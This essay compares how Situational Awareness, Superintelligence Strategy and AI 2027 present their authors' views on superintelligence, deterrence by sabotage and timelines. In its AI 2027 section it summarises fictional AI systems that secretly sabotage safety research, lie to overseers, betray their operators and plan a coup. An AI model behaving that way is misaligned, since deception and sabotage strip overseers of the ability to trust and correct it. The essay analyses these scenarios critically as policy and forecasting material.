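Anthropic has been the fund's largest private holding since early 2025. When the company went public in November 2026, the stake was worth 14.8 times what the fund had paid for it. Aschenbrenner is married to the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Freedom Bunker, Aschenbrenner disclosed the marriage in the letter and said that the couple never discuss confidential company information and that he now needs clearance before trading the shares.

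In the same letter he is extremely optimistic about Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* reports that he thought its annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under the kind of tighter restrictions that Amodei's essays on pacing AI had made investors consider. Analysts expected $130 billion for the whole of 2027. His figures are higher partly because they extrapolate from sales at the end of the year, but that cannot explain most of the gap.

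His interests make these claims weaker evidence of what he believes, because someone with a large holding might praise the company whatever he thought of it. But they are not evidence that he disbelieves what he wrote. Someone sincerely convinced that Anthropic would become the world's most profitable company would buy as much of it as he could, and so have the same conflict of interest. He also published his trend lines before the fund had bought any shares, which somewhat favours sincerity, though he was already raising money for the fund.

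Some readers worried from the start about Aschenbrenner combining a hedge fund with a think tank for AGI. Messinger wrote in *ChanaMessinger's Shortform* that this made her nervous, though she thought the fund probably mattered less than the influence of his ideas on policymakers.

### Does the essay help create the race?

A more serious criticism is that Aschenbrenner's account of the future makes that future more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his narrative is "performative", although he suggests it is descriptive. It draws on a 2023 study by Nathan Sears of why states failed to eliminate plausible threats to humanity's existence during the twentieth century. Sears blamed what he called national securitisation, in which leaders present a danger as a threat to their own nation and turn to military force, deterrence and the balance of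 power. In his account, this repeatedly prevailed over presenting the danger as a threat to humanity, which gives leaders more reason to remove it together.

A numerical example shows how an essay could start a race between the United States and China. Each country scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each should race only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to race. American officials who think there is a 40 percent chance that China will race should therefore hold back. If an essay raises their estimate to 60 percent, they should race, and Chinese officials who see this should race too. The essay's prediction of a race would then come true even if China had not originally planned to race.

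If racing alone is worth 4, each country should race regardless of what it expects the other to do, and the race could start without an essay urging it. Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage implies something like this second case. His critics could answer that the claim assumes the winner keeps control of what it builds, so the dispute over the essay partly depends on how difficult control is. His investments provide no evidence about that.

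The critics also dislike the essay's nationalism. Aschenbrenner titled one chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", and he wrote in the introduction that "if we're lucky, we'll be in an all-out race with the CCP", and if we're unlucky, a war. In *The AI guys meet national security*, amerex called the essay a manifesto with "some disturbing features". Calling a race the lucky outcome gives officials little reason to explore a treaty. In his defence, Aschenbrenner did write about dangers to everyone, including rogue superintelligence and new biological weapons. But he wanted an American lead first, and a nonproliferation regime that the United States would enforce on the rest of the world.

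The best reply to the charge is that he was forecasting what governments would do, whether or not he liked it. *Situational Awareness* partly supports this. He writes in the chapter on the Project that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and repeats the point near the end. One of his headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He also says that he would "almost never" advocate heavy government involvement in technology, and that he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

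The same chapter also contains a good deal of advocacy. Another heading is "Why The Project is the only way", and he concludes that the Project is "the only sane one" of the options. He repeats the phrase "we will need the government". A forecaster who thought the Project would happen anyway would not need to spend so many pages arguing that it should, although he might want to show how officials will come to see it.

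His favourite historical example also counts against the Project being inevitable. Leo Szilard drafted the letter Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the government then formed a committee on uranium. Aschenbrenner stresses how slowly officials moved after that, citing Szilard's view that they delayed the work by at least a year. If warnings from a few well-informed people can start or speed up a government project, his own warning might do so too. He could sincerely predict the Project while also favouring it and helping to bring it about.

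Whether he did help is harder to establish. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work, cites the essay in its notes next to a post by Ivanka Trump, who had praised the essay. This shows that people interested in a national project had read him, but they might have written the same report without him. Dubach checked the essay's dated forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of those he examined about technology and infrastructure had held up. He also found that commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. This counts against Aschenbrenner's political forecast so far, though the window he gave for the Project runs to 2028. It also suggests that his narrative influenced Washington less than his critics feared.

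His influence on markets is easier to see. Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old's $1.5 billion hedge fund* (2025) called belief in AGI one of the most powerful forces in the AI economy, and his fund turned some of that belief into investment in companies that supply power and computing. By his own account, the fund also arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix. After the November letter leaked, shares in SharonAI, a little-known computing provider that he favoured, rose by more than 50 percent, according to Hindustan Times. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* lists the company among the fund's holdings. Readers who act on his forecasts can help make them come true, so a rise in a share he recommended is poor evidence that he was right about AI.

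## Superintelligence Strategy: a plan in the language of deterrence

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build superintelligence before China. Nine months later, in March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that rival states would sabotage any such attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit known for a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. They wrote in the vocabulary of nuclear strategy. Hendrycks, at least, was worried about extinction, but someone who read only their summary could conclude that all three worried about China and terrorists and hardly at all about extinction.

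### How the deterrent is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks explained the mechanism two weeks later in a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025).

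The scenario in *Superintelligence Strategy* begins when a country has AI systems that are good at AI research. Hendrycks imagines a laboratory with about 200 researchers suddenly gaining 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. He supposes this might lead to superintelligence in about a year.

A rival government that found out about the project would fear that the builder might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country. It would also fear that the builder might keep control, use the AI to locate the rival's nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles, and then dictate terms. The rival would probably find out, because satellites can detect a trillion-dollar data centre and, in Hendrycks's view, spies could read a laboratory's internal messages by exploiting a single unknown flaw in Slack.

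The rival therefore threatens sabotage. It could secretly degrade the AI's training, attack the data centre's computers or power supply, or as a last resort bomb the site. Hendrycks thinks disabling the nearby power plant would usually be enough. A builder that expects sabotage either doesn't start or first negotiates terms its rivals can accept.

An example with invented numbers shows when the difficulty of controlling AI matters to the argument. Suppose the rival loses 100 if the builder succeeds, whether the builder keeps control of the AI and dominates the rival or loses control and the rival is destroyed. Sabotage works three times in four and brings the rival an expected loss of 20, mostly from the risk of war. Because sabotage prevents an average loss of 75, which is more than 20, the rival should attack however likely it thinks the builder is to keep control.

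The builder's choice does depend on how likely it thinks it is to keep control. Suppose it gains 100 from a superintelligence it controls, loses 100 from one it doesn't, and loses 30 if saboteurs wreck the project. A builder that is 90 percent sure of keeping control expects to gain 80 from finishing, so only sabotage that works at least 73 percent of the time will deter it. A builder that puts its chances of control at 50 percent expects to gain nothing, so any chance of successful sabotage will deter it.

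The rival must also believe that the project is close to success. If the rival put the chance of that at one in four, sabotage would prevent an average loss of only about 19. The rival would lose more than that by carrying out the sabotage, so it would wait.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to make this standoff less dangerous. Governments would announce in advance how they would respond to each step, and would build data centres far from cities so that an attack on a power plant would not black out millions of homes. They would also let each other inspect their AI projects, perhaps using an AI inspector that reads the code and reports only yes or no.

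Deterrence is one of three parts of "Superintelligence Strategy". The second, nonproliferation, would keep advanced AI from terrorists by tracking AI chips as governments track uranium, and by guarding the files that contain trained models. The third, competitiveness, includes adopting AI weapons and making AI chips in America in case China invades Taiwan.

### The versions

Superintelligence Strategy came out in a 10-page standard version and a 32-page expert version, both with the same three parts. There were also versions for other readers. The table shows what each version included about losing control of AI and about human extinction.

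| Text | Main readers | Loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert version | Policy professionals | The last of three threats, with about four pages in all | "Omnicide" appears in the discussion of loss of control |
| Executive summary | Officials short of time | One of two outcomes that a rival would fear | Absent |
| CAIS newsletter | People who follow AI safety | One of two outcomes, near the start | Absent, except for a mention of "existential threats" |
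| Statement by CAIS's political arm | Policymakers | One of several "challenges" | Absent |
| Hendrycks's commentary on LessWrong | People worried about AI takeover | In passing | Absent |

The expert version of "Superintelligence Strategy" says that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have "expressed existential concerns" about technologies they helped to create. This refers to the 2023 extinction statement, which Hendrycks's own organisation published, though the paper does not mention that there.

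In these texts, "survival" and "existential" can refer to a state or to the human species. In the executive summary, a controlled superintelligence threatens the survival of other states. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says the strategy can "reduce existential threats". A general may take this to mean threats to his country and a safety researcher may take it to mean threats to humanity, so both can approve the sentence.

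The political arm's statement appeals most strongly to Washington's concerns. In *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, calls the paper "a call to action" and urges policymakers to adopt it partly "to ensure U.S. leadership". Writing for the public in Time on 6 March, Hendrycks and Schmidt also began with American leadership. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* opens with DeepSeek R1, a new Chinese model, and President Trump's description of it as a "wake-up call".

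The article appeared in print later that month as *A Cold War Model for AI* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025). The online version described AI as "perhaps" the most geopolitically precarious technology since the atomic bomb, but the print edition dropped the "perhaps". Magazine editors choose headlines and cut words to fit a page, so these changes are poor evidence of what either man thought.

The LessWrong version is the most surprising. Many people on that forum expect AI to kill everyone, and would have welcomed a promise that deterrence could prevent this. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), Hendrycks instead reproduced the executive summary and added comments on chip security, weapons that could defeat a nuclear deterrent, and why an American "AI Manhattan Project" would fail. He argued that rivals would see an American superintelligence as a threat to their existence whether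 or not America controlled it. He may have thought that these readers needed persuading about geopolitics but not about extinction. He also knew that officials and journalists could read the post.

In the LessWrong copy of the summary, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April revision of the paper, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence", which sounds much less like a plan to attack. The difference looks like tailoring, but the authors may just have improved their summary between March and April.

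### How the paper dismisses a moratorium

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a moratorium. The authors write in the executive summary that voluntary pauses by industry "cannot change this reality", meaning the race for military dominance. In the expert version, they consider three existing strategies: leaving AI alone, halting it by agreement, and seeking an American monopoly. They reject the halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because countries that could not verify a treaty or back it with force would break it.

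Like the invented author's claim to security officials that a moratorium is not viable, this dismissal is weak evidence of belief on its own. Hendrycks explained the same view more fully to Lawfare, saying he didn't expect companies to "voluntarily halt" because competition largely determines what they do. He advised campaigners to pressure governments instead of "whining at OpenAI". Lawfare's audience overlaps with the paper's, so the repetition adds little evidence. Hendrycks also advises Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which it would suit for campaigners to leave companies alone. But he explains his pessimism in detail, and it fits his recommendation, since someone who thinks companies can't restrain themselves has good reason to look for a threat that would restrain them.

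"Superintelligence Strategy" dismisses a voluntary halt, but its own plan, if it worked, would produce something close to a compulsory one, limited to superintelligence. A commenter on LessWrong described the plan as a way to ensure that neither China nor the United States can build superintelligence without at least implicit consent from the other.

### What Hendrycks says elsewhere

Hendrycks's earlier work leaves little doubt that he takes extinction seriously. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that competition between AI developers would favour selfish AI systems, which could eventually displace people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote with two colleagues the same year, covers malicious use, an AI race, accidents within organisations, and rogue AI. Three of these four dangers reappear in *Superintelligence Strategy* as terrorism, strategic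 competition and loss of control. He therefore did not invent the dangers of terrorism and an arms race for an audience of officials, though he listed rogue AI last.

When Frazier asked Hendrycks on the podcast whether he was sleeping better than in the early days of ChatGPT, Hendrycks put the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, or "extremely poorly for all of us", at about 50-50, down from around 80 percent some years before. He said this to an audience of security specialists two weeks after publishing a summary that left extinction out. He was open about the belief with them, but he had left it out of the text he most wanted them to read. Catastrophe is also a broader category than extinction, so his 50 percent can't be compared directly with MIRI's expectation that everyone will die.

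He was more optimistic partly because there was now "more of a strategy". He wanted something to be "lying around" for officials once AI became impossible to ignore, and hoped they would then turn to MAIM. He had spent part of the previous week in Washington explaining it.

The interview also differs from the paper on a matter of fact. *Superintelligence Strategy* states in its abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" in which the AI superpowers find themselves, and calls MAIM the default regime in a heading of the expert version. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think the idea had been on China's radar. The two accounts can both be true if the paper means only that data centres are already easy to sabotage. But a threat deters only those who expect it, and a reader of the abstract would probably think that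 the deterrent was already working.

### Is deterrence a way to slow AI down?

Someone who wanted to delay superintelligence but expected officials to laugh at the request might well write *Superintelligence Strategy*. The expert version even includes the admission that a standoff "postpones the emergence of superintelligence". Hendrycks told Lawfare that states would prevent a dash for superintelligence unless it happened under more agreeable conditions, such as a multilateral project that shared the benefits, and that this would come "much later on".

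Hendrycks's advice on security supports the same conclusion. He argues against trying to make American laboratories proof against a superpower, although most people in Washington want to keep Chinese spies out of them. He says the effort would take years, drive away many of the laboratories' best researchers and make rivals more nervous, and he wants protection against terrorists and insiders instead. This is the closest the plan comes to a statement against interest, because an author who cared mainly about an American lead would be unlikely to recommend leaving the laboratories open to Chinese espionage, and many of the officials he was addressing would dislike the idea.

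There is also evidence against the reframing. "Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that its measures "do not halt but stabilize progress", and the proposals in its chapter on competitiveness would speed up a good deal of AI development. Hendrycks seems to believe in this part too. He told Lawfare that forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan this decade at 20 percent or more, and that the United States was "sleepwalking into" the disaster of losing Taiwan's chip factories. If he wanted less AI of every kind, he would not be so troubled by the loss of most of the world's AI chips.

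The evidence suggests that Hendrycks wants to postpone only superintelligence, while letting ordinary AI advance, and that he believes mutual threats are the only thing likely to postpone it. If so, the recommendation is sincere, but *Superintelligence Strategy* recasts the reason for it. The paper asks governments to act because a rival's superintelligence would threaten their power, while Hendrycks probably cares at least as much about the danger to everyone.

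The argument from power is also sound, and people who fear extinction use it themselves. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz tells readers who deny the risk to humanity that they are "very wrong", but adds that even if they were right, superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not building it. A Chinese official who has never worried about rogue AI can follow this reasoning without trusting an American's opinion about alignment.

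### Three authors and one text

All this concerns Hendrycks, who has left the most evidence of his beliefs. Schmidt and Wang, who also signed the paper, may have had different reasons. Three months after it came out, Wang left Scale AI to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. He may think a company can build superintelligence without the bid for national dominance that the paper warns against, or he may never have taken its warnings as seriously as Hendrycks did.

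Superintelligence Strategy has three authors, so it contains only what all three were willing to accept. A sentence in it may express one author's deepest conviction while the other two merely tolerate it. A belief that one of them holds strongly may be missing because a co-author objected to it.

Silence is therefore even weaker evidence of what an author believes in a joint text than in a plan by one person. When Hall, the invented economist, wrote nothing about loss of control, a reader's estimate of the probability that it worried her fell from 0.5 to 0.36. If she had two co-authors, each with a 0.3 chance of striking out any mention of it, the estimate would fall only to 0.44.

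Journalists and colleagues attributed *Superintelligence Strategy* to whichever author suited them. Nolan (2025) named all three authors in the summary, but the headline, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, attributed the warning to Schmidt alone. The Action Fund called it the Center for AI Safety's paper. The Washington Times (2025), reporting Hendrycks's warning of a new technological Cold War, described his co-authors as "other prominent AI researchers", although Schmidt and Wang were known mainly as executives.

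In September 2025, Hendrycks replied to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which he wrote with Adam Khoja instead of Schmidt and Wang. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) still predicted that capable nations would threaten to sabotage a rival's project, and hoped that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. Since Hendrycks defended deterrence even without Schmidt and Wang, he is unlikely to have accepted the idea merely to get two famous names on his paper.

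### Texts written for many signatures

The 2023 statement takes the logic of joint authorship much further. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that priority with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it. A second sentence about what governments should do would have lost some of them, because those who wanted a halt and those building the technology were unlikely to agree on it. Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement.

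A signature is fairly good evidence that the signer considers extinction a serious possibility, but it is almost no evidence of what he would do. It also doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is, because someone who put the chance at 2 percent could sign as sincerely as someone who put it at 90 percent.

Readers can also find claims in such a sentence that its signatories never made. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), quotes the statement and then criticises attempts to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. The statement lists extinction from AI as a priority alongside nuclear war, and a person could agree with that while thinking the two would unfold quite differently.

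The same caution applies to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by AI company employees from July 2026. An employee who wants a six-month delay and one who wants to stop for good can both favour pacing. But employees who sign a public letter about their own industry may risk more than academics who sign one, so their signatures may be better evidence that they care about the problem.

### What the critics took the authors to believe

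Security specialists mostly judged the paper as a theory of deterrence. In a RAND commentary the same month, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with MAD. MAD discourages countries from using weapons they already have by threatening to retaliate. MAIM would stop a country from acquiring a new capability, which makes it more like a preventive strike on a nuclear programme. Such a strike might fail, or start a war between nuclear powers. These objections apply equally whether the authors fear extinction or only China. The authors thank Rehman in the expert version, so he knew something about the project.

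Several commenters on LessWrong raised similar doubts. One pointed out that nobody outside an underground data centre could tell whether its researchers were still catching up with ChatGPT or about to make a breakthrough. Another thought cyberattacks would disable a data centre for weeks at most.

Readers who worried about AI takeover disagreed about whether the paper stated its authors' real beliefs. One commenter on LessWrong assumed it did, and objected that it gets the central fact wrong, because the winner of a race between America and China will be "just some AI". That is a fair criticism of a plan that relies on states to manage superintelligence, but a poor guess about what Hendrycks believed, since he had just put the chance of catastrophe at one in two. Another commenter took the paper for advocacy, and thought it was clearly addressed to the security establishment and had therefore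 emphasised terrorists "instead of talking about x-risks", meaning risks to humanity's existence. That is closer to the truth about the emphasis, though Hendrycks had also written about malicious use for readers who did not need to be persuaded that way.

The forum member who selected the post for wider attention praised it for explaining AI's dangers to the national security world with "surprising candor", especially about missile strikes on data centres. They also complained that the authors, like Aschenbrenner, kept presenting what they wanted as inevitable. Hendrycks's admission that China was not yet paying attention to MAIM supports the complaint.

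The missile strikes led to an argument about Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had proposed in a 2023 article, also in Time, that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international ban on advanced AI. People had mocked him, and one commenter recalled being told that the article was among the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy. Another thought his proposal was not very different from the paper's, except that it lacked the escalation ladder, chip tracking and other details that would show officials he understood the difficulties. A commenter who worked in Washington policy was puzzled that anyone had considered the article a gaffe, and wrote that the gaffe there would be to call AI a major national security threat and then rule out military force.

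## AI 2027: a scenario that differs from its authors' forecasts and recommendations

Critics accused Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks of presenting what they wanted as inevitable. *AI 2027*, by contrast, tells a story its authors hoped would not come true, though some readers took part of it for a recommendation. The year in the title was also not quite the authors' best estimate of when AGI would arrive, though many readers thought it was.

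Five people wrote *AI 2027* and released it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-authors were Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the Harvard student Romeo Dean.

### A story told month by month

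AI 2027 starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants and covers 2027 month by month. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems to help with its own research, and AI 2027 measures that help with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 4 in March 2027, when OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of its best engineer faster and more cheaply. It reaches 10 in June and 50 in September. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so AI 2027 estimates that a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace.

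In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. In September the company's researchers find signs that the latest model, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging their safety work, while the leading Chinese laboratory is only two months behind. Somebody leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The reader then chooses an ending. In the "race" ending the committee keeps using Agent-4 and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending it votes 6 to 4 to reassess, and people stay in control.

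Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write in *AI 2027* that hardly anyone had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, then discarded the result and started again many times. On the project's website (AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*), they add that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Writing a concrete story made them notice questions they had missed, and it will let others judge later who was right. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

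Kokotajlo also sees scenarios as a way to test plans. He told Lawfare that many plans prove unworkable when somebody spells out in detail how to carry them out, and that people who expect to muddle through should also have to describe how they would do it.

The same details make the story persuasive. Alexander, a popular blogger, volunteered to rewrite the team's material in an engaging style, and the website credits him with "the fun parts". Every added detail makes a story less likely to be true as a whole, but people often find the detailed version more believable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Lifland acknowledges the lower probability in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He says that vague statements are more likely to be true, and that the team accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for specific hypotheses.

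The authors say that AI 2027 is not "a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. They also say they wanted to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future, so they did hope to influence their readers, though not to persuade them of a particular policy.

### The year in the title

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published nine months after the scenario, collects the team's old forecasts. It gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, meaning the date by which each thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. AGI here means, roughly, AI that at least matches the top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches AGI during 2027, between the superhuman coder in March and superintelligence in December.

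| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When *AI 2027* came out, both men thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027, and Lifland expected it about four years later. The team revised its forecasts in April 2026 and again in August. The August figures assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

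The authors explain the gap by saying that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year. The mode can easily be earlier than the median, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take decades longer than expected. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives these chances:

| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5% | 20% | 15% | 11% | 9% | 40% |
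| Running total | 5% | 25% | 40% | 51% | 60% | 100% |

Her mode is 2027, provided she spreads the last 40 percent over many years. Her median is 2029, when her cumulative probability passes 50 percent. If she has to set a story in one year, 2027 is the year most likely to be right, and she can sincerely choose it while being 75 percent sure that AGI will come later. A reader who mistakes 2027 for her median will think she puts the chance of AGI by then at about 50 percent, twice what she believes.

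"Our most likely year" is a true statement about her beliefs, but the mode also depends on how finely she divides up time. If she had used two-year periods, 2028–29 would have been more likely than 2026–27, at 26 percent to 25 percent.

Writing a story step by step also tends to produce an early date. A project might have four stages, each with a 70 percent chance of taking three months and a 30 percent chance of taking a year. An author who asks what is likeliest to happen next will write "three months" four times and finish in a year. That is the most likely single sequence, but its chance is only 24 percent, and the median time for the project is 21 months. Real projects usually hit a delay at some stage, but the author of a story has to choose which one. *AI 2027* went through many rewrites, which may have corrected for this, but its method favors an early date.

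The mode only partly explains the date. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline was close to the median of Kokotajlo, the lead author, when they began writing. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, but the scenario's timeline didn't change. By publication, the team could defend the date only as a mode.

None of this suggests that he chose 2027 to frighten people. He had been giving 2027 as his median since December 2022, before the project existed. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within about three years, because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50 percent by then. He also announced a later median just before the launch, which he would have had no reason to do if he wanted the most alarming date.

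Lifland, by contrast, put his name to a story in which AGI arrived years before he expected it. His median forecast was 2031, while his co-author's was 2028. As with *Superintelligence Strategy*, a joint text can express a view that one author holds and another only tolerates. A reader could not have told from the title alone which man held which forecast.

The difference between their forecasts turns out not to be a crux, at least for what governments should do. Their medians were about four years apart in January 2026, but six months later both signed Plan A, which includes a delay until 2040. The exact date is probably not the first place to look for the belief that separates this team from its opponents, although a median of 2070 might well change the recommendation.

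### The slowdown ending

The happier ending of AI 2027 is called "Slowdown," but it delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 if the committee races to April 2028 if it slows down.

OpenBrain spends those months bringing in several dozen outside safety researchers and catching Agent-4 lying. It then shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker successor that has to reason in plain English, so that people can read its thoughts. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President effectively closes the AGI projects of five rival American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Diplomats discuss a deal with China but don't reach one. The President decides to race for victory, and in July 2028 the two countries' AI systems negotiate their own treaty. The Chinese system is secretly working for itself and betrays its masters. In about 2030, a bloodless coup planned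 by the AI systems brings elections to China. Meanwhile, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the most powerful technology in the world. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that control.

In a box at the end, the AI Futures Project calls the slowdown ending its best guess at how people might "muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles. It says that this is not a plan anyone should aim for, but that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it. The group does endorse voting to slow down rather than race. It promised to publish its real recommendations later and said they would be quite different.

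Some readers still took the slowdown ending as a goal. One who accepted the story's premises listed things an ordinary person could do, including holding Nvidia shares and moving to the United States, where the benefits would be concentrated. The last item was publicising *AI 2027* so that politicians would press for the slowdown. The layout encourages this reading, since people who have to choose between a red ending with extinction and another without it will naturally feel that the second is the right answer.

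Because the two endings differ in how the committee votes, a reader could also wrongly conclude that the vote alone saves humanity. The slowdown ending also relies on what the authors call "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". If making AI safe turned out to be much harder, the same vote might only delay extinction by four months. One reader noticed this and asked for a third version, in which alignment is as hard as in the bad ending but the people in charge make wiser decisions.

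That is close to Plan A, which the team published 15 months later. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) summarises the plan's demands for transparency and for spreading power more widely. Plan A differs from the slowdown ending on nearly every point that a policymaker would have to decide.

| | Slowdown ending (2025) | Plan A (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | April 2028 | 2040 |
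| Deal with China | Diplomats fail, and AI systems make one after superintelligence exists | Governments make a verified deal years beforehand |
| Who builds advanced AI | One American project that absorbs its rivals' computing power | Several companies in several countries |
| Who can see what they are doing | Members of a small committee and their staff | Outsiders, who can check everything but the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |

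A reader who took the slowdown ending for the authors' plan would have concluded that they favoured merging the laboratories, keeping the work secret and beating China, but they want more or less the opposite. Their denial in 2025 was weak evidence of their views, since anyone accused of advocacy could have written it, but Plan A is good evidence that they meant it. Plan A took them a year of work, and it would have been odd to publish it if they had been content with the earlier ending.

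Plan A states its authors' beliefs in a way that *AI 2027* did not, though they still had an audience in mind. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was good to recommend what would actually be good, even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. The boldness of the proposal fits that view, and the team's worry about putting off Washington readers affected the presentation more than the policy. Alexander wrote for both texts but explained on Astral Codex Ten that he kept his name off the second partly so that he could discuss it freely with "less PR blowback". Some of the ambiguity of *AI 2027* also remains. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favourable review, observes that the story's tone implies the handover of control to AI will go well, while the authors seem careful never to call the decision wise.

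### Did the title mislead people?

The critics have a good case, and most of the evidence for it is in AI 2027 itself. The title names a year earlier than either Kokotajlo's or Lifland's median forecast. The introduction calls the scenario "our best guess", which most people would take to mean the date they should expect. In a footnote to those words, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote that their median was "somewhat longer" than the story, which was "something like our mode". The gap was one year for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland, but readers had to consult a separate technical forecast for those figures. The introduction to the printable version mentions neither mode nor median.

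In its main text, AI 2027 describes AI going from the level of a research engineer to surpassing all humans during 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess". The phrase seems to refer to the speed of the change, because the text adds that it could be five times slower or faster, but a hurried reader would think it referred to the year.

The team had also shared a graph that was supposed to show how AI would improve under its forecasting model. An online critic pointed out that the curve did not match what the model typically produced. The team agreed and apologised, and in December 2025 it replaced the graph on the website with a trajectory the model had actually generated, and marked both authors' medians on it.

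The authors reply that they were never confident about 2027 and said so several times in the text. They have a point, since they warn on the website that the forecast becomes much less reliable after 2026 and compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war. They also published dated corrections on the page. In July 2025 they noted that their model's median had moved back by a year and a half. In November they added a paragraph to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been the modal year and that their medians were later.

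The confusion still reached the newspapers. When the team released a new model around the turn of the year, several outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. The Daily Mirror said it would reveal "exactly how long is left". In its January post, the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied it was once sure of 2027, and that others had compared its old mode with a new median. Comparing 2027, the old mode, with December 2030, the new median, makes it look as if Kokotajlo's forecast moved by about three and a half years, when his median moved by about two and a half. Some outlets also presented Lifland's settings on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's view, and the team then changed the default.

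The team took part of the blame, admitting that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode "very prominently". This admission was mildly against the team's interest. The team also conceded the main point, since reporters could not easily have made the right comparison before that post gathered the numbers in one place.

I think the title is closer to a change of emphasis than to a false statement, because an author can set a story in a particular year without predicting that it will happen then. The authors gave everybody the most dramatic of their honest estimates and gave the less dramatic ones to people who looked for them. It is hard to say whether they did this for effect, since a novelist with no cause to promote might also have picked the most likely year.

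### How the predictions have done

*AI 2027* makes numerical predictions in its early chapters, so readers can check them without knowing its authors' motives. It predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. For early 2026 it predicted 80 percent on OSWorld and 85 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking problems.

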